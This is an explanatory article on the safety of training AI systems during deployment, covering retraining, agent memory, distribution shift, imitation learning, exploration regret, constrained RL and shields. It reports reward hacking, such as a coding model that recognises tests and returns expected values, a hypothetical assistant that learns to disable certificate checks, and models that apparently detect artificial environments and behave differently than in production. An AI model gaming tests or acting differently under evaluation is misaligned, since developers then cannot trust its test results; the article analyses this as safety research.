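# Training AI Systems in Real-World Deployment: The Safety of Learning in the Field and in the Lab

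## What does it mean for an AI system to learn in deployment?

In situ learning, also called learning in deployment or in the field, means training an AI system on experience from the setting where people use it, such as a road, a hospital ward, a chat window or a company's code. Developers of most AI products instead finish training the system in a laboratory before they test and release it, so customers use the same system that the testers examined. Developers who do train on real-world use go about it in widely different ways. One may retrain a model twice a year on records of what users did, while another may try to update the model after every exchange.

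### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Most current AI models are networks of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training changes the weights, which store what the model has learned.

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that include the right answer. The model produces an answer, a program measures how far it is from the right one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. An example might be a scan with a radiologist's diagnosis for a medical model, or a request with a good solution for a coding assistant. People usually collect and check these examples before the model is released.

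Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score, called the reward signal. The system acts, receives the score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes rewards that follow human preferences from rewards that a computer can verify, as when a program checks a mathematical answer. RL has its own fault, reward hacking, in which a system raises the score without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected values.

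Developers mostly do reinforcement learning before release, in simulated environments, even though it sounds like learning on the job. Both reinforcement learning, which uses scores, and training on examples can happen in a laboratory or in the field. The difference is where the scores or examples come from.

### Train, freeze, test, release

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process for a language model as linear: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. During training, the developer periodically saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. The developer picks one, tests it and ships it as a frozen model, meaning that its weights do not change while people use it. Any improvement has to come in the next version, which goes through the same steps.

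Tests of a frozen model are valuable because users get the same model that was tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update themselves, lists what a released checkpoint accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one exact set of weights. The paper argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of this certification, which matters more than the computing time. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, made a similar point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, saying that people trust a model with static weights because what worked yesterday should work today.

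A frozen model's weights stay the same while the world changes. This can lead to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. A coding assistant whose training data ends in January has no information about a software library released in March. It will also repeat a mistake in a customer's code after a hundred corrections, because the corrections don't change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights either.

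### Four degrees of in situ learning

ISO/IEC (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, defines continual learning as incremental training "on an ongoing basis during the operation phase" of a system's life. Researchers usually also require that the system keep what it knew before. This is hard because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers first showed in 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting.

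The standard's definition doesn't specify how often the training happens or who looks at the result. Suppose a programmer works at a company whose software stores all times in UTC, the world's reference time. Her coding assistant suggests a line that uses local time, so she rejects it and types the correct line herself. What happens next depends on the degree of in situ learning.

Under periodic retraining, the assistant does not change that day. If her settings permit it, software logs the suggestion and the correction. Weeks or months later, the developer's staff select useful records, train a new version on them and test it in the laboratory. They also have time to run the new model in shadow mode, in which it processes live inputs and software records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. They can then use a staged release, giving the update to a few users or sites first and to more only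 if the results are good. Carmakers that retrain driving software on recordings from customers' cars follow the same pattern.

With rapid retraining, this loop takes hours. Her rejection becomes a low score, a training program combines it with many others, and the assistant she opens the next morning may have different weights. Developers still test the new checkpoint before release, but no team can study each version at that pace, so they rely mostly on automated tests, which catch the faults their designers thought to look for.

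Developers move this quickly because RL works best on on-policy data, which is data from the same version of the model that they are now training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), which describes the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, explains that the standard formula for improving a model from its rewards holds only for actions that the model itself produced. After an update, the clicks already collected come from the old model, so the developer has to put the new one in front of users to get on-policy data again.

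With live updating, the weights change with each interaction. The programmer's correction shifts them at once, and the next suggestion she gets comes from a model that nobody has tested. The developer can only check afterwards, by sampling the assistant's behaviour and restoring an earlier checkpoint if it has got worse. Gradual change away from the version that passed the tests is called drift. If all customers share the same weights, her rule about UTC may also affect the code the assistant suggests to teams that store local time for good reasons. The developer can instead give each customer a small private set of extra weights and leave the main model alone. This keeps her rule from affecting other customers, but the developer then has thousands of slightly different models to monitor.

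So far the assistant has learned from suggestions it would have made anyway. A system that explores tries actions whose results are uncertain, partly to learn what those results are. It might show the local-time line to some programmers and the UTC line to others, then learn from which they accept. Some programmers get a worse suggestion as a result. Nobody can check what the system will learn before it tries an action, so the safeguard has to be a limit, set in advance, on what it may try. Exploration does not require live updating. Jain describes it within a loop of rapid retraining, where the algorithm lets the model act partly at random and then reinforces whatever earned reward. A bad guess about code briefly distracts a programmer, but a bad guess about a drug dose could harm a patient.

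### Memory without new weights

An assistant can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Many AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, run inside a program called a harness. The harness stores notes between sessions and includes them in the model's input. After the programmer's correction, the assistant writes "this project stores times in UTC" in a file. In the next session, the harness adds that line to the model's input, and the model follows it.

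The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for agents, puts both routes into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the agent stores outside them, e for its new experience, and U for the procedure that uses this experience to update θ, s or both. The subscript n counts the updates. Weight training changes θ, while an agent with a frozen model changes only s.

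The two routes differ most in how easily mistakes can be corrected. The programmer can open the file, find a mistaken note and delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from the weights, and for this reason it does not count memory as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* does, and this wider definition seems more useful for safety because notes can change what an agent does as much as training can. Tests of an agent with an empty notebook may therefore not show how it will behave after a customer has used it for six months.

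An agent can improve a good deal through memory alone, without changes to its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent that stored corrections in an external memory succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared memory with weight updates directly. The researchers gave a small language model 109 tasks from four environments, including a single code repository and a single database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. When nothing carried over between tasks, the model solved 28.8% of them on average. The best way of adding records of its earlier attempts to its input raised this to 49.4%, and adding RL updates to the weights raised it to 51.6%.

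The RL weight updates added only about two points, but they also changed how the agent worked. With records alone, it often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its answer, and the updates helped restore both steps.

Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be in real use. The model made 16 parallel attempts in every round, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and an automatic grader scored them all, whereas a real programmer corrects a mistake once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around that limit, which stores past experience so that it can train on it repeatedly. The paper reports the opposite ranking on an adversarial task, where weight updates carried over better to new cases and caused less forgetting than records in the input did. Two experiments on such different tasks cannot show which method is better in general.

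### Two different dangers

A deployed AI system can do harm because its developer released it before training it well enough, or because of what it learned after release.

The first danger arises in the coding assistant if its training included too little secure code and it suggests a database query that lets an attacker read private records. The fault is in the weights at release, and every user is exposed to it until the next version. Better testing might find it, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict risk in real use. The first danger also includes harm from distribution shift, in which the software around the frozen assistant changes and its training no longer covers the work.

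Suppose the assistant passed every test before release and always left on certificate checks, which a program uses to confirm that it is connected to the right server. These checks cause annoying errors, so hurried programmers tend to accept suggestions that turn them off, and the reward signal counts acceptances. After some weeks of rapid retraining, the assistant turns the checks off without being asked. Its score has risen, but its code is less safe. A test before release could not have found this fault because the retraining introduced it afterward.

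With good records, a developer can tell whether a failure comes from the original training or from learning in deployment by sending the same request to the released checkpoint and the current one. If both fail, the original training was insufficient, but if only the current one fails, learning is the likely cause. For an agent with memory, the comparison has to include its notes as well as its weights. Harm from exploration is harder to classify because a trial can hurt someone before any weights have changed. It counts as harm from learning because the system took the action in order to learn.

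More experience, including from the field, is a natural remedy for insufficient training, but preventing harm from learning calls for less experience or stricter filtering of it. A developer who releases an immature system and expects its users to finish the training exposes them to both dangers.

### What is in use in late 2026

Periodic retraining is ordinary commercial practice. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train models on what users of its coding assistant, Copilot, type and receive on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The data includes filenames and the structure of code repositories, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub's product chief says that, by the company's own figures, training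 on data from Microsoft employees had already raised the rate at which users accept suggestions.

Some commercial language models are retrained rapidly, but this is unusual. The clearest case is Cursor, which can ship a new checkpoint of its coding agent as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor's autocomplete model, which handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, is also an example of exploration in commercial use. Machine learning engineers more broadly have long retrained models on streams of new data. *Continuous ML*, an O'Reilly textbook chapter on the practice, warns that it makes automatic verification more important. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software has a new feature for adapting deep learning models to changing production conditions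 in factories.

More AI products now have memory. *Continual Learning Exam* names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as examples with built-in procedures for storing notes and reusable skills. Such systems still learn unevenly. The benchmark gives agents 120 series of five linked work assignments, and the best system completed 47.7% of the assignments even with feedback and a second try.

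Updating large general-purpose models while they are in use is still at the research stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* tested all its agents with frozen weights, and the November experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues used a small model on benchmark tasks. Google's Nested Learning, in which parts of a network update at different speeds, is also a research prototype. Companies disclose little about the systems they run internally, so private work may be further along.

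Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects no solution to continual learning within the next few years, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying one would arrive in 2026. The papers from October and November of that year do not so far support Douglas's prediction.

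## What can a system learn in the field that it cannot learn in the lab?

In the lab, developers can train a model on whatever they can collect, write down or simulate. In the field, a system can also learn from local conditions that nobody recorded and from situations it gets into through its own mistakes. To get this experience, developers give up much of the control that makes supervised training safe.

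### What controlled training does well

Mistakes during supervised training hurt nobody. A model can misread 10,000 stored X-rays on its first day without harming the patients, because doctors treated them long ago. If it made the same mistakes on new patients, a doctor would have to catch every one to keep them safe.

Developers can also check the labels, the right answers attached to the examples, before a model learns from them, but in practice they often check only some. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and used them to train a program that labelled the rest of a set of more than 42,000 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

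Labels from the field are usually even less reliable, because a hurried programmer may accept a suggestion without reading it carefully. A doctor's correction is a good label, but the system gets no correction when the doctor agrees with a wrong reading.

Stored data makes training repeatable. A developer who suspects that one batch of examples caused a fault can remove it, train again and compare the results. A developer can also run a simulated task as many as 128 times from the same request, whereas a real user provides one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing systems for AI training, explains this difference in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

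An auditor can reopen a stored dataset years later. Zech and colleagues looked through their images only after training, and found that scanners in Mount Sinai's emergency department had stored them with inverted colours. Developers can also keep logs of field experience, but the model's actions affect what data those logs contain, so an auditor needs the intermediate checkpoints as well as the data to reconstruct how a fault arose.

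In the field, a system can learn from rare cases that a laboratory dataset would probably miss. Suppose a software tool fails in a peculiar way once in 100,000 coding sessions. A laboratory dataset of 5,000 sessions has about a 95% chance of missing the failure, while a product with a million sessions a day encounters it about ten times daily. If laboratory staff know about the failure, staging it is better than waiting for it, because they can repeat it as often as they like. But they cannot stage a case that nobody has thought of. They also cannot stage one that is not yet possible at the time of training, as Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

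### Accuracy at a different hospital

Zech and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in a new setting. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, then tested them on images they held back from training.

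Their measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of the training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
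| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The score was lower elsewhere in all five comparisons, and three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two were both in Indiana, which had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, perhaps too few for a moderate drop to reach significance.

The score of 0.931 is misleading. By the researchers' labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so a program that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. That shortcut is useless within a single hospital, where the jointly trained model scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources, partly by detecting a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

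To test whether the shortcut lowered accuracy elsewhere, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that a model can score better in its developers' tests while getting worse elsewhere. However, the task was a simulated screening involving no doctors or patients. The hospitals' labels also followed different standards, which may explain part of the drops in the table.

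Learning on site would let a model adjust to its own hospital, but it could still learn shortcuts there. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A pneumonia detector that kept training at Mount Sinai could therefore raise its score by recognising the scanner. Accuracy can also vary within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 detector scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, though the researchers also investigated whether the way they had divided the data explained the gap.

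More data from the old setting does not always help, because the data may fit several rules equally well. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and one day finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant.

The same ambiguity appears in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right wall, still jumping over gaps and enemies. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, so the agent could learn the difference only from levels where the coin was somewhere else.

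Plaut proposes that a system in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help. The results so far are modest. In his group's CoinRun tests, several elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. He also points out that some failures in deployment come from faults that were already present in training, which the developers missed or accepted, and not from distribution shift.

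### Why copying an expert can fail

A system that drives a car or edits code can cause its own distribution shift, because its actions affect what it encounters next. A pneumonia detector, by contrast, does not change which patient comes next. Such self-caused shift matters most for imitation learning, in which a developer records an expert at work and trains a model to choose the same actions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, building on earlier work by two of them. Suppose that a task has T steps and that each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst outcome). In situations that the expert visits, the model chooses a different action from the expert at an average rate of e per step. The extra cost of using the model instead of the expert has a limit, which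 follows in a few steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the model stays in situations that the expert also visited. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance that the first one comes at step t is at most e.
2. After that mistake, the model may be in a situation that no recording covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at this step and at every later one, or T − t + 1 in all.
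3. Adding up over all the steps gives e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is eT(T + 1)/2.

If mistakes are concentrated at the start, where each one can spoil the whole run, the total can be nearly twice as large. The general bound is therefore

extra cost ≤ eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If each mistake cost 1 and had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be only eT = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles this expected cost but quadruples the bound.

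A driver who never leaves the lane produces no recordings of how to get back into it, so more recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues saw this in a racing game with a track floating in space. They trained a simple steering program on a human expert's laps, and the car kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first drives, and the model learns from the recordings. Then the model drives, and the expert reviews the situations it got into, including the bad ones, and gives the action he or she would have taken in each. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains the model on all of it and lets it drive again. After several rounds, the data covers the situations the model itself gets into.

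The bound changes because e now measures mistakes in the model's own situations, including those it reaches after going wrong. Over T steps the model makes eT mistakes on average. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ ueT + a constant that does not grow with T

With the same numbers, the first term is u × 0.001 × 100 = 0.1u, against 10 for plain copying. If the expert can correct a mistake with an added loss of 2, u is 2 and the term is 0.2. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which is 100 here, and the term is then 10, the same as for plain copying. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable.

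The comparison also assumes the same e in both cases. In practice, DAgger's e may be larger, because the model has to learn the right action in a wider range of situations.

In the racing game, after 15 training rounds of one lap each, the program trained with DAgger never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., plain copying left Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's data included those stuck positions, and the controller learned to get out of them. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. There the program's previous guess is only a small part of the input for the next letter, so a mistake does little to make that input unfamiliar.

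All three experiments ran on a computer, where a fall does no harm. DAgger can therefore run entirely in a laboratory if the simulator is good enough. On a real road, the model has to get into bad situations before an expert can label them, which puts people at risk.

### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the case against plain copying is weaker than it looked. They study a model trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training measure for language models, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They prove that the loss in performance need not grow with T at all under certain conditions:

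- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly.
- The model uses the same weights at every step.
- The total reward for a run has a fixed cap, R, however long the run lasts.

With high probability, the model then falls short of the expert by at most

8R × log(2M/d) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, M is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and d is the chance that the guarantee fails. T does not appear. With a million candidates and d = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5, so 1,400 recordings keep the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can cost something, R grows with T and so does the bound, but only in proportion to T rather than T².

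This does not contradict Ross and colleagues, because the two results fix different quantities. Ross and colleagues assume a given error rate per step, and under their bound the chance of going wrong somewhere in a run can rise with the run's length. Foster and colleagues instead assume a given number of recordings and show that training can keep that chance low for the whole run. They also prove that, under their conditions, no method that consults the expert during learning can do better in every case.

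Their experiments mostly support this. The shortfall did not increase significantly with longer runs in tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. It did increase with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex expert.

The conditions may not hold outside a computer. In the experiments, the copying network had the same design as the expert network, so a perfect copy was possible. The steering program in the racing game was a weighted sum of pixels from a 25 by 19 image, which could hardly reproduce everything a human driver does. When no available model matches the expert, the factor of T can return. Foster and colleagues give an example in which standard copying has a bound of order R × T × e₀, where e₀ is the lowest error rate that any available model can reach. If every step can cost 1, this bound again grows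 with T².

They expect that interaction will often help in practice, for reasons that depend on the problem. For example, an expert's usual behaviour may be very hard to copy even though recovering from a poor copy is easy, or a system may learn more from a situation that the expert never visits. A better reason to train in the field than the length of a task is that the model cannot see or represent everything that guides the expert, and its mistakes lead to situations that the recordings leave out. Length is not a good reason by itself.

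### Robots and real materials

A simulator could easily supply those missing situations if it were accurate, but the physics that robots encounter is hard to simulate. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) notes that a robot can practise for millions of steps and still meet something new when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. It describes work by Ying Wang and colleagues on a world model, a system that predicts the results of actions. Their model responds to such mismatches while it is planning. Cloth, liquids and cardboard add to the difficulty because their behaviour depends on details that a simulator would have to get right.

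The robotics company Physical Intelligence let its robots practise on real materials. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model that controls a robot's two arms using camera images and a written instruction. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, the team gave it more demonstrations and then had it attempt the task repeatedly.

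People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert watched and took over by remote control when something went wrong, much as in DAgger. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Software used these predictions to label an action positive if it had brought success closer than expected and negative if it had not, and labelled all human corrections positive. The team retrained the model on all the data, including failures, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the software always supplies the label "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that accompanied progress in the data.

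The benchmark for the result was the same model with demonstrations alone. Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and it cut the failure rate roughly in half. The team broke down two other tasks by round:

- In folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without any corrections. Successful folds per hour rose by about 50% over two rounds.
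- In assembling cardboard boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to step in. Output fell after the first round and reached about twice its original level after the second.

The study's clearest example of a system learning to avoid a specific mistake came from a separate test. The researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often led the original model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again with no corrections, the model folded it properly 97% of the time.

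Corrections accounted for only part of the improvement. Amin and colleagues say that expert interventions fix large errors but cannot improve subtle qualities such as speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and the quality of the takeovers varies. The training method also mattered, since two established RL methods given the same data struggled to improve on the demonstrations.

The company tested its own product, and the comparisons do not include a model that received the same number of extra demonstrations. The results show that practice helped, but not that it was a better use of the operators' time than giving more demonstrations. The team also retrained the model periodically instead of updating it live, and people had to reset the scene between attempts. Each round of training started from the original pre-trained checkpoint instead of the latest one, which the team found useful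 for avoiding drift. Mistakes also did little harm because a person can refold a shirt, so u was small.

### Simulated computers and real users

Developers can build a realistic simulation of a workplace more easily for coding agents than for robots. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding agent Composer, told Sequoia Capital that public GitHub repositories provide a very large number of practice environments. Once a model installs the software a repository needs, the copy is ready to use. Some tasks require more setup, such as testing a change to a database, which requires a running database.

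A lab copy of a coding environment does not include the programmer who would use it. A practice task has a fixed request and usually an automatic test for success, whereas a real user may ask for something vague, change her mind halfway through or reject working code because her colleagues will find it hard to read. Developers can have another model play the user, but that model can only imitate reactions covered by its training. Records of real use contain users' actual reactions, including those nobody predicted.

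An artificial environment can also teach a model habits specific to that environment. Cassano said that Cursor tries to mimic a user's computer as closely as possible because a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake. The model then behaves differently than it does in production and tries tricks that earn a higher reward. Dzhulgakov agreed that RL is very good at encouraging cheating.

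These remarks come from an interview with two companies that were promoting a joint product, and neither man said how often this happens or gave a measurement. The claim is still plausible, and it does not require the model to be aware of anything. If only practice tasks have missing services or unusually tidy files, RL can reinforce a trick that works when those cues are present, much as the pneumonia detector could use a metal token to infer the hospital. The agent's laboratory scores would then poorly predict its behaviour on a customer's computer.

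Although Cursor has plenty of real use to train on, it first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation, and trains it on live feedback only once it is good enough to release. One reason, Dzhulgakov pointed out, is that a failed attempt in simulation wastes some computing time, while the same failure in production gives a user a bad experience. Cassano added that people will not use a bad model, so it would receive no feedback to learn from.

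## How much harm does learning by trial and error cause, and can it be limited?

A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and in the field these affect real people and equipment. Researchers measure this harm as regret, the total loss compared with having made the best available choice every time. If the best choice would have led to 5,000 failures and the learner had 5,043, its regret is 43 failures.

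### The cost of finding the better option

Suppose a cooling plant can run on either of two control rules. Rule A fails in 5% of decisions and rule B in 8%, and each failure leaves a room slightly too warm for a few minutes. The plant will make 100,000 decisions, and nobody knows in advance which rule is better.

A short trial does not reliably show which rule is better. After 20 uses of each, there is about a 23% chance that B, the worse rule, has failed less often than A. A learner that dropped A because of this result would collect no more data about it and would never discover the mistake. To avoid this, the learner has to keep trying the rule that looks worse, in case it only had bad luck. When that rule really is worse, each use adds 0.03 failures on average.

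A good learner retries a neglected rule less and less often. One common method gives each rule an optimistic score, its upper confidence bound, which is its success rate so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The learner uses the rule with the higher score. A rule's margin shrinks as the rule is used and grows slowly while it is unused, so the learner eventually tries a neglected rule again.

In 1985 Lai and Robbins worked out how rarely a learner can afford to do this. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a version of their result for outcomes that are either a success or a failure. With two options, the average number of uses of the worse one is, in the long run, at least

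ln(n) / kl(p, q)

where n is the number of decisions, p is the failure rate of the worse option and q is that of the better one. The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.08 and q = 0.05, kl is about 0.00808. Dividing the logarithm of 100,000, about 11.51, by kl gives about 1,425 uses. At 0.03 extra failures per use, the learner has about 43 extra failures.

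| Strategy over 100,000 decisions | Uses of rule B | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient learning (Lai–Robbins estimate) | 1,425 | 43 |
| Permanent even split | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Choosing rule B for good | 100,000 | 3,000 |

The figure of 43 is a rough guide, not a strict minimum. The bound is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit. It also covers only methods that learn well whatever the failure rates are. A learner that always used rule A would have no regret here, but it would do badly if the rates were reversed. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on regret for finite runs of one upper confidence method, assuming rewards follow a bell curve. The leading term of these limits matches the Lai–Robbins bound.

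The number of extra failures grows with the logarithm of n, so there are fewer per decision as a system gets more use. With a million decisions, the estimate rises only from 43 extra failures to 51, while the even split causes 15,000. The reduction is much smaller when the two rules have similar failure rates. If rule B failed 5.5% of the time, the formula would give about 45,000 uses of rule B and 225 extra failures, only slightly fewer than the 250 from an even split.

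### When one mistake is too many

Regret is a sum of losses, so under this measure enough good decisions can make up for any failure. That is reasonable when a room gets too warm for five minutes, but not when an accident destroys the plant.

Suppose each use of rule B also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an accident. Over 1,425 uses, the chance of losing the plant would be about 76%. Even though the learner would be exploring about as little as the theory allows, it would probably never reach the later decisions that were supposed to make up for the harm of exploring. If the accident did as much damage as 100,000 ordinary failures, it would outweigh anything the learner could gain by telling the two rules apart. DAgger's advantage over plain copying likewise depended on someone being able to correct a mistake after it happens.

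Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some errors that they cannot undo. For example, a company cannot unsend a wrong invoice, but it can send a corrected one. Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that live exploration is ruled out when an error is both catastrophic and irreversible and no guardrail would catch it.

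A learner cannot discover by trial and error that an action is catastrophic without causing the catastrophe. The knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical model, a simulator, an engineer's rule or the record of someone else's accident. The usual remedies build that knowledge into the system before it starts to learn.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Ordinary RL maximises a single score. Constrained RL adds a second one, the cost, and looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a limit, d. A common way to train such a system is Lagrangian relaxation:

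1. Engineers define the cost, such as minutes above a temperature limit, and choose d.
2. The algorithm maximises reward − λ × (cost − d), where λ is the price of each unit of cost.
3. If the average cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ. If it is below d, the algorithm lowers λ.
4. Training repeats these adjustments until the behaviour settles close to the limit or below it.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes this method among its real-world cases.

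A limit on the average cost still permits single violations, including severe ones. Suppose the limit, d, is an average of one minute of overheating a day. A controller that overheats the servers for one minute every day meets it, but so does one that avoids overheating for 99 days and then overheats them for 100 minutes on the next, which could ruin the equipment. The limit also applies only to the finished behaviour, not to the training. The system exceeds the limit while λ is too low, and λ rises only in response to those violations, so this kind of training is safest in a simulator. The method also assumes that the cost score includes every harm that matters.

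Choosing the penalty weight, λ, can be hard in practice. Rawat describes MuZero-RC, a Google DeepMind system that decides how much data to use for each frame of a compressed video. Its developers found that no single λ worked well for every video, so they switched to a method in which the system competes against its own past results. MuZero-RC still exceeded its data limit on about 20% of test videos, compared with 64% for the standard controller. Sometimes exceeding the limit is acceptable here because an oversized video is only a nuisance.

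For more serious harms, engineers can set hard constraints that apply at every step. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for scheduling work across data centres, includes a controller with hard constraints on temperature and capacity, along with soft constraints that it can break for a penalty. The controller plans a few steps ahead and replans when new measurements arrive. Its hard constraints apply to the temperatures its model predicts, so the real temperature can still exceed the limit if the model is wrong.

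### Shields

A shield is a separate program between the learner and the equipment. Engineers first verify which actions are safe in each situation. When the learner proposes an action, the shield passes it on if it is one of these, and otherwise blocks it or substitutes an allowed action. Unlike a limit on average cost, a shield works from the first day of training, because it does not depend on what the learner has learned.

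*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, supports correcting actions in this way. It describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate existing operation and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. This greatly reduced temperature violations compared with penalizing them in the reward, and the controller still saved a substantial amount of power. Some of the improvement may have come from the imitation rather than the correction.

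Deciding which actions belong in the safe set is the hard part, because an action can be harmless now but leave no safe option later. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes plants with several chillers, the machines that cool a building's water. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, to avoid wear. Before switching one off, a controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can meet demand for the next two hours. A shield that checked only the current temperature would allow the shutdown, and the controller could not restart the chiller during those two hours if the afternoon turned hot.

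If a shield's safe set is too small, the learner loses useful options, and someone will probably notice. If the set includes a dangerous action, nothing unusual happens until the learner tries it. Exploration makes this more likely, because a learner that tries unusual combinations can find a gap in the shield that the old controller never came near.

### Fallback controllers and human help

A fallback controller is an older, trusted system that takes over when the learner does something unacceptable or has no permitted action left. This works only if monitoring software detects the problem early and the fallback can recover from the state the learner left. The method suits cooling because buildings already have conventional controllers and usually warm up slowly. It would not help much after a software agent deleted the only copy of a database.

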